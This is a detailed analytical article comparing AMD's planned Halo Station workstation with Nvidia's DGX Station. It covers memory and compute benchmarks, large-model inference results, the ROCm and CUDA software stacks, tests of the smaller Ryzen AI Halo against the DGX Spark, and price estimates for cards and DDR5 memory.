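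| System memory | 496 GB | 2,000 GB (4 times) | 2,000 GB (4 times) |
| System memory bandwidth | 396 GB/s | 410 GB/s (1.03 times) | 410 GB/s (1.03 times) |
| All memory | 748 GB | 2,288 GB (3.1 times) | 2,576 GB (3.4 times) |
| All bandwidth | 7.5 TB/s | 8.4 TB/s (1.12 times) | 16.4 TB/s (2.2 times) |

With four accelerators, AMD's machine has 3.4 times as much memory as the DGX Station. With two, it still has 3.1 times as much, so the accelerators account for little of the advantage. The two-accelerator prototype has 14% more HBM than Nvidia's machine. Its bandwidth is 13% higher on paper, and about 5% higher if AMD's "delivered" 3.6 TB/s per accelerator is compared with the 6,875 GB/s that StorageReview measured on the DGX Station.

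That small lead exists only because Nvidia cut its specifications. In 2025 Nvidia promised 288 GB of HBM at 8 TB/s, the same as two MI350Ps provide. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA DGX Station Systems Available At Last* (2026) reports that Nvidia reduced both figures by about 12% just before orders opened in March 2026. It infers that Nvidia is using partly defective B300 chips with seven of their eight memory stacks working. AMD could make similar cuts before 2027, which is another reason to treat the prototype's figures as provisional.

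### Comparing the arithmetic

StorageReview also measured how fast the DGX Station's GPU multiplies large grids of numbers, which is most of the work in prefill. It tried many grid sizes and reported the best sustained speed at each precision. The table compares those speeds with two and four times AMD's "delivered" figures for the MI350P.

| | DGX Station, measured | Two MI350Ps, AMD's figures | Four MI350Ps, AMD's figures |
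|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit (NVFP4 or MXFP4) | 6,134 TFLOPS | 4,598 TFLOPS (75%) | 9,196 TFLOPS (150%) |
| FP8 | 3,909 TFLOPS | 3,058 TFLOPS (78%) | 6,116 TFLOPS (156%) |
| BF16 | 1,967 TFLOPS | 1,426 TFLOPS (72%) | 2,852 TFLOPS (145%) |

On these figures, two cards have about three quarters of the DGX Station's computing speed, and four have about one and a half times its speed. The two-card prototype is the closer match in power consumption, since its cards may draw 1,200 W together.

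The comparison is rough because AMD's figures for its air-cooled card are preliminary engineering estimates, according to DataCenterNews Asia Pacific, whereas StorageReview measured a liquid-cooled machine and kept the best result from many grid sizes. Multiplying the AMD card's figures by two or four also assumes that the cards never wait for each other, which favours AMD. The other differences could favour either company.

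Comparing the advertised peaks would be worse. Nvidia advertises 20 petaFLOPS (20,000 TFLOPS) for the DGX Station, a figure that assumes sparsity. Without sparsity, the peak is 15,000 TFLOPS, and StorageReview reached 41% of that. AMD's 4-bit peak for four cards is 18,400 TFLOPS without sparsity. A buyer could therefore conclude that Nvidia is slightly ahead, or that AMD leads by 23% or, from the table, by 50%.

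Faster arithmetic also speeds up a model by less than these ratios suggest. On the DGX Station, 4-bit arithmetic is about three times as fast as BF16. But when StorageReview ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, for 128 simultaneous users, switching from BF16 to NVFP4 raised output by only 66%, from 17,278 to 28,698 tokens per second.

The Llama results can also be compared, very loosely, with those of a real MI350P. In Liqid's test, one card produced 4,653 tokens per second with a model of about the same size. The DGX Station was about six times as fast with short prompts and 1.4 times as fast with long ones (6,744 tokens per second). Its GPU has 1.8 times the bandwidth of an MI350P and, on the table's figures, 2.7 times the computing speed, so hardware alone probably doesn't explain the sixfold gap. Liqid may have used longer texts, or AMD's software may have been less efficient. Four cards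 at Liqid's rate would produce about 18,600 tokens per second, between the DGX Station's two results.

### What happens when a model outgrows the GPU

The most useful results in StorageReview's August 2026 review come from models of different sizes. StorageReview ran them remotely on a machine that MSI hosted, using vLLM, which AMD's recipes also use. In one test, each user sent a 512-token prompt and received a 512-token answer. In another, the prompts had 8,192 tokens and the answers had 1,024. The table gives the results for the 512-token prompts.

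| Model, in NVFP4 | Size of the weights | Weights outside HBM | Tokens per second, one user | Tokens per second, all users together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7 | 125 GB | None | 193 | 4,801 (128 users) |
| MiniMax M3 | 233 GB | 21 GB | 197 | 1,041 (32 users) |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra 550B | 307 GB | 114 GB | 43 | 168 (32 users) |
| GLM-5.2 | 433 GB | 216 GB | 36 | 139 (32 users) |

(Readers who check the original should know that a few of its figures conflict. For one user of MiniMax M2.7, the total including prompt tokens implies 212 tokens per second instead of 193. The totals for Nemotron with long prompts are identical to those for MiniMax M3, evidently by mistake. The other figures in the table agree with their totals.)

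One person could use any of these models comfortably. At 36 tokens per second, GLM-5.2 takes 14 seconds to write a 512-token answer, while MiniMax M2.7 takes less than 3. The difference is far greater with many users. Thirty-two people using GLM-5.2 would each get about 4 tokens per second and wait two minutes for the same answer. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which fits in HBM, produced a total of 1,766 tokens per second for 32 users, nearly 13 times as many as GLM-5.2.

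The results for the three larger models are also best cases. StorageReview used speculative decoding, which drafts several tokens and checks them in one pass. The model normally rejects some of the drafts, but StorageReview set the software to accept a fixed number of tokens every time regardless of quality, three for MiniMax M3 and GLM-5.2 and five for Nemotron.

This setting makes a large difference. If each pass yielded three tokens, GLM-5.2 completed only 12 passes per second, and Nemotron's 43 tokens per second at five per pass means about 9. If the model had rejected every draft, the speeds would have been about 12 and 9 tokens per second. Real use should fall between these speeds and the measured ones, and an owner whose drafts kept being rejected could turn drafting off to make each pass quicker. *Nvidia GB300 Specs*, a page from the reseller pi3g, lists about 35 tokens per second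 for a single Nemotron request but doesn't describe the test.

The slow memory explains most of these results. GLM-5.2 runs 12 passes per second, so each pass takes 83 milliseconds. In that time, the Grace processor's memory can deliver about 32 GB at the measured 390 GB/s. That is 15% of the weights stored there, a plausible share when a pass checks several tokens that each use different experts. StorageReview reached the same conclusion because long prompts barely reduced the speed for one user, from 36 to 35 tokens per second.

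HBM also limited the number of users. StorageReview stopped at 32 users for both GLM-5.2 and Nemotron because the GPU had no room for more KV caches. On long prompts, MiniMax M3's output peaked at 278 tokens per second with two users and fell to 241 with four, although only 21 GB of its weights were outside HBM.

### The same models on AMD's cards

GLM-5.2 would fit in the four-card Halo Station's HBM with about 143 GB to spare, and Nemotron would fit with about 269 GB to spare. Neither would fit in the two-card prototype's 288 GB. Converting Nemotron from NVFP4 to MXFP4 would shrink it to about 292 GB, still slightly too large even before counting any cache.

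The case for AMD's design is strongest with these models. On four cards, no weights would have to come from slow memory. The cards would exchange partial results over PCIe instead, which takes time but involves far less data when they generate answers. For Kimi K2.7 Code, the earlier estimate of 45 to 85 tokens per second for each of four users comes to 180 to 340 in total. pi3g lists 40 to 50 tokens per second in total for a Kimi model of similar size on the DGX Station. This comparison is weak evidence because it sets an optimistic estimate against a reseller's figure, but even if the estimate were three times too high, the four-card version of AMD's machine would still be about as fast.

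Like the DGX Station, the prototype could not fit all of GLM-5.2's weights in HBM. StorageReview left 34 GB of the DGX Station's HBM free for caches and working space. With the same reserve, two MI350Ps could hold 254 GB of the weights. The other 179 GB would go into DDR5, compared with 216 GB outside HBM on Nvidia's machine. But two PCIe links can carry those weights to the cards at only 128 GB/s, a third of the speed measured on the DGX Station. If the Threadripper instead did the calculations for the experts stored in DDR5, and the software divided the work well, the two machines might perform about equally.

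MiniMax M3 is a better match for the prototype. Its 233 GB of weights almost fit in the memory of Nvidia's GPU, and two AMD cards have 36 GB more HBM than that GPU, which is more than the 21 GB that StorageReview had to move off it. But the prototype would have to split the model between two cards, and each card needs some working space of its own.

Below that size, Nvidia has a clearer advantage. A model of between about 144 and 252 GB can run on the DGX Station's single GPU but needs at least two MI350Ps. A smaller one, such as MiniMax M2.7, could run on one MI350P, but that card has 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth, compared with 7.1 TB/s for Nvidia's GPU. An owner with four cards could run four copies for different users and produce more total output than the DGX Station, but each user would probably wait longer for an answer.

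### What one large GPU is worth

Single-GPU machines are also easier to program, as some Cornell researchers found when Nvidia gave them early access to a DGX Station in February 2026. Cornell's *Putting the NVIDIA DGX Station to Work at Cornell* compares the DGX Station with the university's shared machines, including one with four Nvidia H100s.

One of the researchers, Anmol Kabra, used reinforcement learning to fine-tune small models. In this method, a model writes several attempts at each problem and learns from the better ones. On the four H100s, a 4-billion-parameter model ran out of memory beyond a batch size of 8 with 4 attempts per problem, even after Kabra moved some of the data into system memory. The DGX Station handled a batch size of 32 with 16 attempts per problem. Kabra then moved on to 7-billion-parameter models.

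H100s usually have 80 GB each, so the four cards probably had 320 GB of HBM. That is more than the DGX Station's 252 GB, but they still ran out of memory first. Data that several cards need often has to be copied to each of them, and a job can fail when one card is full even if another has space. Kabra might have fitted more onto the H100s with better settings, but avoiding that work is much of the appeal of a single GPU. The four-card Halo Station would have more memory per card than the H100s, but its owners would face the same kind of problem.

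The speed comparison is weaker evidence. Kabra found that training a model with 0.6 billion parameters took about a third as many GPU-hours on the DGX Station as on four H100s, and attributed this to communication among the H100s. But the DGX Station's B300 is a newer chip with about 2.5 times the peak BF16 speed of an H100, which could account for most of the difference. With one GPU instead of four, the DGX Station also took about a third longer to finish the run.

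Extra cards can sometimes add relatively little speed, as another of the Cornell tests shows. Christian Belardi used a model with 30 billion parameters to write synthetic training documents. The DGX Station was 5.7 times as fast as one A100, an older Nvidia GPU, and 2.6 times as fast as four, so the four A100s were only about 2.2 times as fast as one. Liqid's MI350Ps scaled far better with a small model, so the speed AMD's machine gains from extra cards will depend on how its owners divide the work.

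### Networking, repairs and the choice of processor

The DGX Station has unusually fast networking for a desktop computer, with two 400-gigabit-per-second ports that together carry 100 gigabytes per second (GB/s). (Nvidia's datasheet gives the total as "800 GB/s" in one place, but the unit should be gigabits.) On paper, two DGX Stations can exchange data faster than two MI350Ps in the same tower, which have about 64 GB/s in each direction, though the delay for each message would probably be longer between the DGX Stations.

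Nvidia supports joining two DGX Stations in this way and advertises the pair as having over 1.4 TB of coherent memory. Of that, 504 GB is fast HBM, still less than in one four-card Halo Station. HP's version starts at $132,000 for a single machine (Leong, 2026, *HP ZGX Fury Packs 748GB RAM And NVIDIA GB300 Starting At $132,000*), so matching AMD's memory by linking machines would be expensive. AMD's prototype also had a network card, but AMD hasn't said how fast it was or whether owners could link two machines.

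AMD's design is easier to change. Nvidia solders the DGX Station's processor and GPU to the motherboard, and ServeTheHome expects that Nvidia would have to be involved in repairing a faulty board. Owners can replace the LPDDR5X modules separately, which is unusual for that type of memory. If one of the Halo Station's two or four accelerator cards failed, the owner could keep working on the others until it was replaced. The owner might also be able to install newer cards later, but AMD would have to sell liquid-cooled versions that fit.

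The Threadripper's other advantage is that it is an x86 processor, and most workstation software is written for x86. Nvidia's Grace is an Arm processor, and StorageReview warns that this rules out some development tools. Many AI researchers wouldn't notice, because the popular AI programs run on both. But an engineering firm that wants to run its existing simulation software alongside a model might find that the software has no Arm version. Nvidia has promised a Windows edition of the DGX Station for the last quarter of 2026, which should make it easier for such a firm to adopt, but the processor is still Arm.

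Nvidia's simplest advantage for now is that people can buy its machine. MSI (2026) began taking orders on 16 March 2026, and *MSI begins shipping its XpertStation WS300 workstation with GB300 superchip* (Wilson, 2026) reported the first shipments in August, about 17 months after Nvidia announced the DGX Station. If AMD took as long, the Halo Station would arrive in February 2028 and miss its 2027 date. AMD may well be quicker, since it already sells the processor and the air-cooled version of the card.

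## Nvidia's lead in software and product range

AMD has not named any software for the Halo Station. The best evidence so far is AMD's plans for the MI350P and reviewers' tests of its small Ryzen AI Halo computer. These suggest that AMD's software runs most popular models but is often slower and less well documented than Nvidia's. Nvidia also sells more kinds of desktop AI hardware, which gives developers more reason to write for its chips first.

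### Between the model file and the chip

A downloaded model can't run by itself, because the file contains only weights and a description of the layers. The engineer with the sixty-page report would also need several layers of software:

| Layer | What it does | On Nvidia hardware | On AMD hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving program | Takes requests, groups them and manages the KV caches | vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp | The same |
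| Framework | Works through the model's layers as a series of operations | PyTorch | PyTorch |
| Libraries | Supply a ready-made kernel for each operation | cuBLAS, cuDNN | hipBLASLt, AITER |
| Language and compiler | Turn new kernels into instructions for the chip | CUDA C++ | HIP |
| Driver | Sends work to the card and assigns its memory | Nvidia's driver | amdgpu |

A kernel is a small program that does one job on the accelerator, such as multiplying two grids of numbers. A large model needs hundreds or thousands of kernel launches for every token it generates. CUDA, which Nvidia introduced in 2007, and ROCm, which AMD introduced in 2016, each include all the software between PyTorch and the driver. llama.cpp has its own kernels and doesn't need PyTorch, which is one reason hobbyists like it.

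People who work only with the upper layers of the software may hardly notice which company made their chip. PyTorch programs written for Nvidia GPUs use the device name "cuda", and the AMD version of PyTorch accepts the same name. In its MI350P brochure, AMD says customers can move their work to the card "without code rewrites". That claim is believable for a firm that runs standard models in vLLM, but much less so for a research group that has written its own kernels in CUDA.

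### Why a tuned kernel doesn't carry over

HIP is so close to CUDA that a conversion program can translate most kernels by changing names. The translated kernels should produce correct results but may run slowly, because programmers tune a good kernel for one particular chip.

Suppose a programmer tunes a multiplication for Nvidia's H100, which has 132 processing units, by cutting the work into 132 equal pieces, each large enough to fill a unit. All the units finish together. The MI350P has 128 units, so it would need a second round for the last 4 pieces, leaving 124 units idle. Cutting the work into 128 slightly larger pieces would require only one round, about 3% longer than each of those two, so the job would finish nearly twice as fast.

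Each compute unit has its own very fast memory, up to 228 KB on Nvidia's H100 and 160 KB on AMD's MI350 series. A kernel that uses 200 KB on the Nvidia chip won't run on the AMD chip until someone rewrites it to work on smaller pieces of data. Nvidia's chips also run threads in groups of 32, while AMD's Instinct chips run them in groups of 64, and the two companies' matrix circuits use different instructions.

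The Ryzen AI Halo has a graphics chip from AMD's RDNA family, while the Halo Station's MI350P belongs to CDNA, which AMD designed for data centres. A developer who tuned a kernel on the Ryzen AI Halo would have to tune it again for the Halo Station. Nvidia's customers face a similar problem because the Blackwell chip in the smaller DGX Spark lacks some of the matrix instructions of the one in the DGX Station.

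Triton, a programming language from OpenAI, hides some of these differences. The programmer describes a calculation in blocks, and a compiler produces code for either company's chips, but someone still has to find the best block sizes for each chip. AMD (2026) says that it and OpenAI are using Triton to speed up GPT-class models on the MI455X, AMD's newest data-centre accelerator.

### ROCm in 2026

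With ROCm, getting reliable speed from a popular model is now harder than getting it to run. AMD publishes 4-bit versions of large open models such as Kimi K2.7 Code and K3, and both vLLM and SGLang work on its Instinct accelerators. But Kimi K2.5 was slow on MI355Xs until March 2026, when it became about twelve times as fast on the same number of accelerators, mainly because of a fix in vLLM.

AMD promises an open-source software suite for the MI350P with no licence fees. It includes "inference microservices", which package a model with a serving program and suitable settings, and tools for dividing the cards among teams. The suite runs on Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across many servers. A single user doesn't need all of this, but a small team sharing a Halo Station might find it useful.

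AMD also promises "Day 0" support, meaning that leading models will run on the card the day their developers release them, but owners benefit only if their software is up to date. In Tom's Hardware's *AMD Ryzen AI Halo review*, Jeffrey Kampman tried to run Qwen 3.6-35B-A3B, a very popular model, on the small Halo. The copy of vLLM that AMD had installed wasn't compatible with the model, so he switched to llama.cpp.

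In July, AMD said the MI350P produced up to 4.2 times as many tokens per second per dollar as the competition. That figure was the highest ratio from tests of Llama 3.3 70B at nine levels of demand, from 1 to 512 simultaneous requests. The model takes up about 70 GB at 8 bits, so it fits on one card. The result therefore doesn't help a buyer who wants to split a trillion-parameter model across four cards.

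AMD ran that test on Ubuntu, a version of Linux. The MI350P brochure doesn't name an operating system and says only that supported features may vary by operating system. AMD has traditionally supported Instinct accelerators only on Linux and offered the Windows version of ROCm only for its Radeon and Ryzen chips. Unless that changes, the Halo Station would be a Linux machine for AI work.

Many AI researchers would be happy with that, but an engineering firm that wanted to run Windows simulation software beside a model would not, and AMD names engineers among its intended buyers. The firm could keep the Halo Station on Linux and use it over the network from Windows PCs, but it would then be using the tower as a small server. Instinct cards also have no video output, and the Threadripper PRO has no built-in graphics, so the owner would need a graphics card for more than a basic display. Four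 double-width MI350Ps would leave no slot for one.

### Tests of the small Ryzen AI Halo

The small Halo is a good test of AMD's software because its hardware is so similar to that of Nvidia's DGX Spark. Both have 128 GB of memory shared between the processor and GPU. The Halo reads its memory at 256 GB/s, and the Spark is less than 10% faster, according to HotHardware's *Ryzen AI Halo Review*. With equally good software, the two should generate answers for one user at about the same speed.

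In *AMD Ryzen AI Halo First Look*, a commissioned study by the research firm Signal65, Addison measured both machines with five models. The table gives the results in tokens per second.

| Model | Writing, Halo | Writing, Spark | Reading, Halo | Reading, Spark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 28.3 | 29.3 | 570 | 1,946 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 53.3 | 50.1 | 1,113 | 2,762 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 13.0 | 11.9 | 274 | 806 |
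| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 63.6 | 66.9 | 1,273 | 2,270 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 56.2 | 57.8 | 809 | 1,818 |

Reading a prompt depends on computing speed, and the Spark did it about two to three and a half times as fast as the Halo. The gap grew with the length of the text. With GPT-OSS 120B, the Halo took 9.1 minutes to read 128,000 tokens it hadn't seen before, compared with 2.1 minutes on the Spark. Kampman waited two to four minutes for the first word at the longest lengths he tried.

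AMD's own comparison avoids this weakness. AMD claimed that the Halo was 7% faster than the Spark with GPT-OSS 120B, Wccftech reported in *AMD tackles NVIDIA 4679 USD DGX Spark AI PC*. But AMD calculated its speeds with a context of 100 tokens, or about 75 words, according to a footnote in its *Go From Idea to Workflow in Minutes*, and few people would buy such a computer to answer questions that short.

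HotHardware's results look better for AMD. Its reviewer gave both machines prompts of up to 64,000 tokens and mostly found them similar in speed, though AMD was about 30% slower at writing in one case, GPT-OSS 20B. The Halo even started its answers sooner than the Spark with Qwen 3.6. That seems to conflict with Addison's figures, possibly because HotHardware's software cached parts of earlier prompts, so the machines didn't have to read everything again.

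The Spark's lead is much larger with many users. StorageReview's *AMD Ryzen AI Halo review* tested both machines using vLLM and up to 64 simultaneous requests. With GPT-OSS 120B and prompts of about 8,000 tokens, the Spark reached 2,760 tokens per second, 8.8 times the Halo's 314. The Spark's faster chip explains part of this gap but probably not all of it, because Addison found that the Spark processed a prompt of that length only about 2.5 times as fast. The Halo's output also fell from 427 to 314 tokens per second when requests increased from 32 to 64, while the Spark's kept rising.

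StorageReview's tests of Llama 3.1 8B give the clearest sign of a software problem. The site ran both the ordinary version and a 4-bit one, with 64 requests at a time. The table again gives tokens per second.

| Prompt and answer length | Halo, ordinary | Halo, 4-bit | Spark, ordinary | Spark, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 and 256 tokens | 407 | 267 | 1,330 | 3,573 |
| 8,000 and 1,000 tokens | 546 | 457 | 1,059 | 2,713 |
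| 1,000 and 8,000 tokens | 235 | 146 | 263 | 588 |

The 4-bit version made the Spark more than twice as fast in every test but made the Halo 16% to 38% slower. The Halo's graphics chip has no circuits for this number format, so the software has to spend time expanding each weight before using it. But the chip also has far less data to read, and other 4-bit formats run on it at good speeds in llama.cpp, so a better kernel could probably recover much of the loss.

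The MI350P does have 4-bit circuits, so the Halo Station shouldn't have the same problem. But its owners would still need someone to have written a fast MXFP4 kernel for every important operation in their model.

The small Halo matches Nvidia when generating text for one user, but that doesn't mean the big machine will. HotHardware measured six to seven tokens per second on the small Halo with Llama 3.1 70B at 3 bits. Files of that kind are about 34 GB, so the memory allows at most 7.5 tokens per second, and the software came close to that limit. Each token took around 150 milliseconds, so an extra 5 milliseconds for starting kernels and scheduling work would hardly have been noticeable. Four MI350Ps could read the active weights of Kimi K2.7 Code in about one millisecond, so the same 5 milliseconds would make each token take about six times as long.

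(One apparent AMD fault turned out to be something else. The Halo handled only 13 sentences per second in a HotHardware test that converts text for searching, while the Spark managed over 100. The reviewer repeated the test on a Windows PC with an Nvidia card and got the same poor result, so he suspected Windows.)

Kampman had more trouble with the way AMD had set up the programs than with ROCm itself. Tom's Hardware reports that AMD put the model folders for ComfyUI, an image-generation program, where an ordinary user can't add files. AMD tells owners to edit a script to change vLLM's model, but its guide doesn't say where the script is. Kampman found it "by dumb luck". He liked Lemonade, AMD's program for trying out models, which also runs on many cheaper AMD computers. AMD could fix these small problems quickly, but it sells the small Halo as a computer that works straight out of the box.

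### The 200-billion-parameter limit

AMD says the small Halo supports models with up to 200 billion parameters. In MXFP4 such a model takes up

200 billion × 4.25 ÷ 8 = 106 GB.

On Linux that would leave about 22 GB for the operating system, the KV cache and everything else. In a guide to running models on the same chip, AMD advises closing other demanding programs when loading the largest models. On Windows the graphics chip can use only 96 GB, according to Addison, so the model would not fit in this format.

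None of the reviewers tried a model of that size. The largest model in the four reviews was GPT-OSS 120B, which was pleasant to use because it needs only about 5 billion of its parameters for each token. A 200-billion-parameter model that used all its parameters for each token would write at most 2.4 tokens per second. Nvidia makes a smaller claim for its own 128 GB machines, advertising its RTX Spark desktops for models of 120 billion parameters.

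Longsys, which makes memory and storage, went far beyond AMD's figure. Amir (2026), in *This tiny AMD PC just ran a massive 397B AI Model*, describes its demonstration of a 397-billion-parameter model on a customised PC with the same AMD chip and 128 GB of memory. To fit in that memory, the model would have to average less than 2.6 bits per parameter. Otherwise the computer would have to keep reading parts of it from the drive, which is far slower. A claim that a computer "runs" a model can therefore mean very little unless the vendor also gives the speed and level of compression.

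AMD's limits on model size seem to follow a consistent rule. *Meet the Next AMD Ryzen AI Halo* (Eng, 2026) gives a limit of 300 billion parameters for the newer version with 192 GB. Both limits equal 0.64 GB of memory per billion parameters, enough for 4-bit weights and a reserve of about a fifth. By the same rule, the 576 GB of HBM in a four-card Halo Station would support 900 billion parameters, and the two-card prototype 450 billion.

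The rule is a little strict for the Halo Station, because its operating system would use the separate DDR5. Even so, AMD's trillion-parameter claim seems to leave less room for caches than AMD allows for a $3,999 computer.

### The two companies' ranges

| Type of machine or card | AMD | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Small desktop | Ryzen AI Halo, 128 GB, $3,999; 192 GB version from $7,299 | DGX Spark, 128 GB, $4,699; similar machines from $3,999; RTX Spark for Windows |
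| Workstation graphics card | Radeon AI PRO R9700, 32 GB | RTX PRO 6000, 96 GB |
| PCIe card with HBM | Instinct MI350P, 144 GB | H200 NVL, 141 GB, from the previous generation |
| Large deskside machine | Halo Station, due in 2027 | DGX Station, on sale |

At the bottom of the range, AMD competes on price and on Windows. The Halo costs $700 less than the Spark, according to Khullar (2026) in *AMD challenges Nvidia's DGX Spark with $3,999 Ryzen AI Halo*. Part of that difference pays for a bigger drive, since the Spark comes with 4 TB and the Halo with 2 TB. Asus sells a machine with the Spark's chip and a 1 TB drive for the same $3,999 as the Halo, and Kampman recommends such machines to professional developers. He thinks even the more expensive Spark would soon pay for itself because developers would wait less. Other makers also sell computers with the Halo's chip and the same amount of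 memory for less than the Halo, including one that Addison lists at $2,799.

The Spark also has a 200-gigabit network connection for joining several machines, while the small Halo has a 10-gigabit one. Two joined Sparks have 256 GB of memory, which matters to people who expect to outgrow a single machine.

Windows was an advantage for AMD in the summer. StorageReview says it was the most common request from people considering a Spark, which runs only Linux. Nvidia responded on 18 November 2026, when ASUS, Dell and MSI began selling small RTX Spark desktops with Windows, an Arm processor and up to 128 GB of memory. Acer, Gigabyte, HP and Microsoft will follow, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA RTX Spark Compact Desktops Out Now*, which reprints Nvidia's press release. Adobe has adapted several programs to the new machines, so the Arm processor will deter fewer buyers than it once would have.

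*NVIDIA Confirms RTX Spark Roadmap Featuring Future N2X, N3 Series Chips Coming* (Richard, 2026) reports that Nvidia has already named later chips for the series, the N2X and N3. At the top of the range, Nvidia expects six manufacturers to offer the Windows edition of the DGX Station by the end of 2026. If they do, and AMD supports its Instinct cards only on Linux, the companies' positions will be reversed, with only Nvidia having a large machine that runs AI on Windows.

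In the middle of the range, AMD's graphics card has a third of the memory of Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000. An owner could match that capacity with three AMD cards, but would then have to split models across PCIe. AMD's MI350P, a much more capable card, fills this gap.

Sales figures for deskside AI computers are hard to find, but Nvidia dominates the wider market for AI chips. AMD's Instinct sales passed $5 billion in 2024, while Nvidia's data-centre business, which includes networking equipment, took in about $115 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. Those figures are old, but ServeTheHome wrote in May 2026 that AMD's revenue from data-centre GPUs, though growing quickly, was still well behind Nvidia's. Developers test their programs first on the chips that most of their users own, which gives new buyers a reason to choose Nvidia.

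### Can AMD win buyers here?

AMD's best argument is that Nvidia doesn't sell a current equivalent of the MI350P. Nvidia's newest chips with HBM come in modules for large servers or soldered to the DGX Station's board. Anyone who wants a current HBM chip on a standard card, for their own choice of computer, has to buy from AMD. ServeTheHome noted that Nvidia had given no sign of planning such a card. Nvidia could make one, since it already makes the chips, but it can sell all of them in more profitable forms.

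The x86 processor also helps, perhaps more than AI benchmarks show. AMD's *Designed for the Agentic Era* argues that a computer can produce tokens faster and still take longer to finish an agent's job, because much of that job runs on the CPU. AMD claims a lead of up to 34% over the DGX Spark.

Third-party measurements give AMD's argument some support. StorageReview found that the small Halo compiled LLVM, a large software project, 72 seconds faster than the Spark. In Addison's test of a typical agent step with GPT-OSS 120B, the Halo was 0.6 seconds slower, so an agent could take about 120 such steps before losing the time saved on one LLVM compile. But the Halo takes seven minutes longer to read 128,000 new tokens, which cancels the time saved on nearly six compiles. Whether AMD's argument holds depends on how often an agent has to read something long for the first time.

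Open software appeals most to organisations that must know exactly what runs on their machines. They can inspect ROCm's code, change it and keep using an old version if AMD stops supporting it. Most buyers will never read the code, but they still benefit when outsiders find and fix faults, as vLLM's developers did for Kimi.

AI coding agents may weaken Nvidia's advantage. In July, AMD announced ROCm.ai, which gives agents such as Claude and Codex knowledge of AMD's hardware and software. It also said it would work with Anthropic for several years, using Claude to speed up ROCm's development. Agents are well suited to tuning kernels because a program can check whether a new kernel gives the right answers and runs faster. If agents can do in a day what used to take a specialist weeks, Nvidia's long head start will matter less. Nvidia can use agents too, but AMD has more easy improvements left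 to find because it is behind.

The Halo Station's owners are less certain to benefit. AMD's work with OpenAI centres on the MI455X, and AMD plans to release the MI500 series in 2027, the year the Halo Station is due. The MI350P card would then be two generations old, and its owners would rely on AMD and outside developers to keep tuning software for it while the largest customers moved to newer chips. But AMD has a reason to continue, because many companies will still be running the MI350X and MI355X, which share the card's architecture.

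Nvidia's software works well on the day of purchase, and a developer can move from a $4,000 computer to a data centre while still using CUDA. Tom's Hardware's review of the small Halo rates Nvidia's documentation and range of supported applications above AMD's, especially for people who are still learning. A researcher who tries a new method every week will often find that it has been tested only on Nvidia GPUs. Even a few days a year spent fixing software to run on AMD could cost more than she saves on the hardware.

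AMD's best potential customers are probably organisations that run a few well-known open models on Linux and keep each one for months. They need only a handful of fast kernels, and AMD has a strong reason to provide them because its data-centre customers want them too. These organisations could rent a server with MI355Xs, test the exact model and vLLM version they plan to use, and find most of the software problems before ordering.

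## Price, and when owning beats renting

AMD hasn't given a price. On the day of the announcement, Tom's Hardware estimated that the processor, memory and two accelerator cards would together cost more than $100,000, and that a better-equipped machine could easily pass $150,000. The "hundreds of thousands" in the article's subheading is more than its own figures support. Six days later, Udinmwen (2026), in *AMD Threadripper Halo Station is probably the world's most expensive desktop PC*, gave $150,000 as the likely price of the four-card version.

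These guesses are close to what a simple sum of the main parts gives:

| Part | Two cards | Four cards |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| MI350P cards, at a guessed $20,000 each | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| 2 TB of DDR5, at a guessed $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Total before storage, power and cooling | $101,000 | $141,000 |

Only the processor has a fairly firm price. The Threadripper PRO 9995WX sells for about $11,000 to $12,000. In *Threadripper Pro Buying Guide*, Justine (2025) reports paying $10,679 for the previous 96-core model. The other two figures look too low compared with sellers' listings.

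### What an MI350P costs

Ordinary computer shops don't sell the MI350P, but HPE offers a version for its servers through resellers. In early September 2026, the reseller Connection listed that card at $96,869.84, though it was temporarily out of stock. The price is nearly five times the guess in the table. At that price, two cards would cost almost twice as much as a whole DGX Station.

The listing is a poor guide to what AMD would charge for the card inside a workstation. It contains at least one error, a weight of 0.44 pounds, which can't be right for a 600 W card with a full-length heatsink. Server makers also charge far more for cards than the chip companies do. In June, Connection listed HPE's server version of the RTX PRO 6000 at $30,990, 2.3 times the $13,250 Nvidia was asking for the workstation version. If HPE applies the same mark-up to AMD's card, AMD's own price would be about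 $41,000. Nvidia has since raised its price to $16,000, which would put the estimate for AMD's card at about $50,000.

The price of the DGX Station suggests a lower figure. If AMD wants the two-card version to match a rival that sells for $100,000, it has to subtract the other parts from that total. The processor costs $12,000, 512 GB of DDR5 costs about $15,000, and the motherboard, drive, case, power supply and cooling might cost another $5,000. That leaves $68,000, or $34,000 per card, with no profit for the machine's builder. AMD makes both the cards and the processor, so it could accept a smaller profit on them to win customers.

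AMD has little reason to keep prices low at the moment. ServeTheHome wanted to test an MI350P but was repeatedly told that customer demand was too strong to spare one (*The AMD Instinct MI350P is a HBM PCIe AI Accelerator*). AMD has also raised prices before when it could. Wccftech's *AMD Reportedly Hikes the Price of Its Instinct MI350 AI Accelerator* (2025) cites a report by the bank HSBC of a 70% increase for the larger MI350 chips.

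### What 2 TB of memory costs

The guess of $50,000 for the DDR5 works out at about $24 per gigabyte. That is near the price of ordinary 64 GB server modules, but 2 TB takes eight 256 GB modules, which cost far more per gigabyte:

| Memory | Price | Per gigabyte | Eight modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 GB modules, DDR5-5600 (July 2025) | $2,776 for eight | $5 | $2,776 (512 GB) |
| 64 GB modules, DDR5-5600 (May 2026) | $7,400 for four | $29 | $14,800 (512 GB) |
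| 256 GB, DDR5-4800, from a refurbisher (December 2025) | $9,999 | $39 | $80,000 (2 TB) |
| 256 GB, DDR5-6400, Axiom (July 2026) | $19,905 | $78 | $159,000 (2 TB) |
| 256 GB, DDR5-6400, Dell (June 2026) | $24,400 | $95 | $195,000 (2 TB) |

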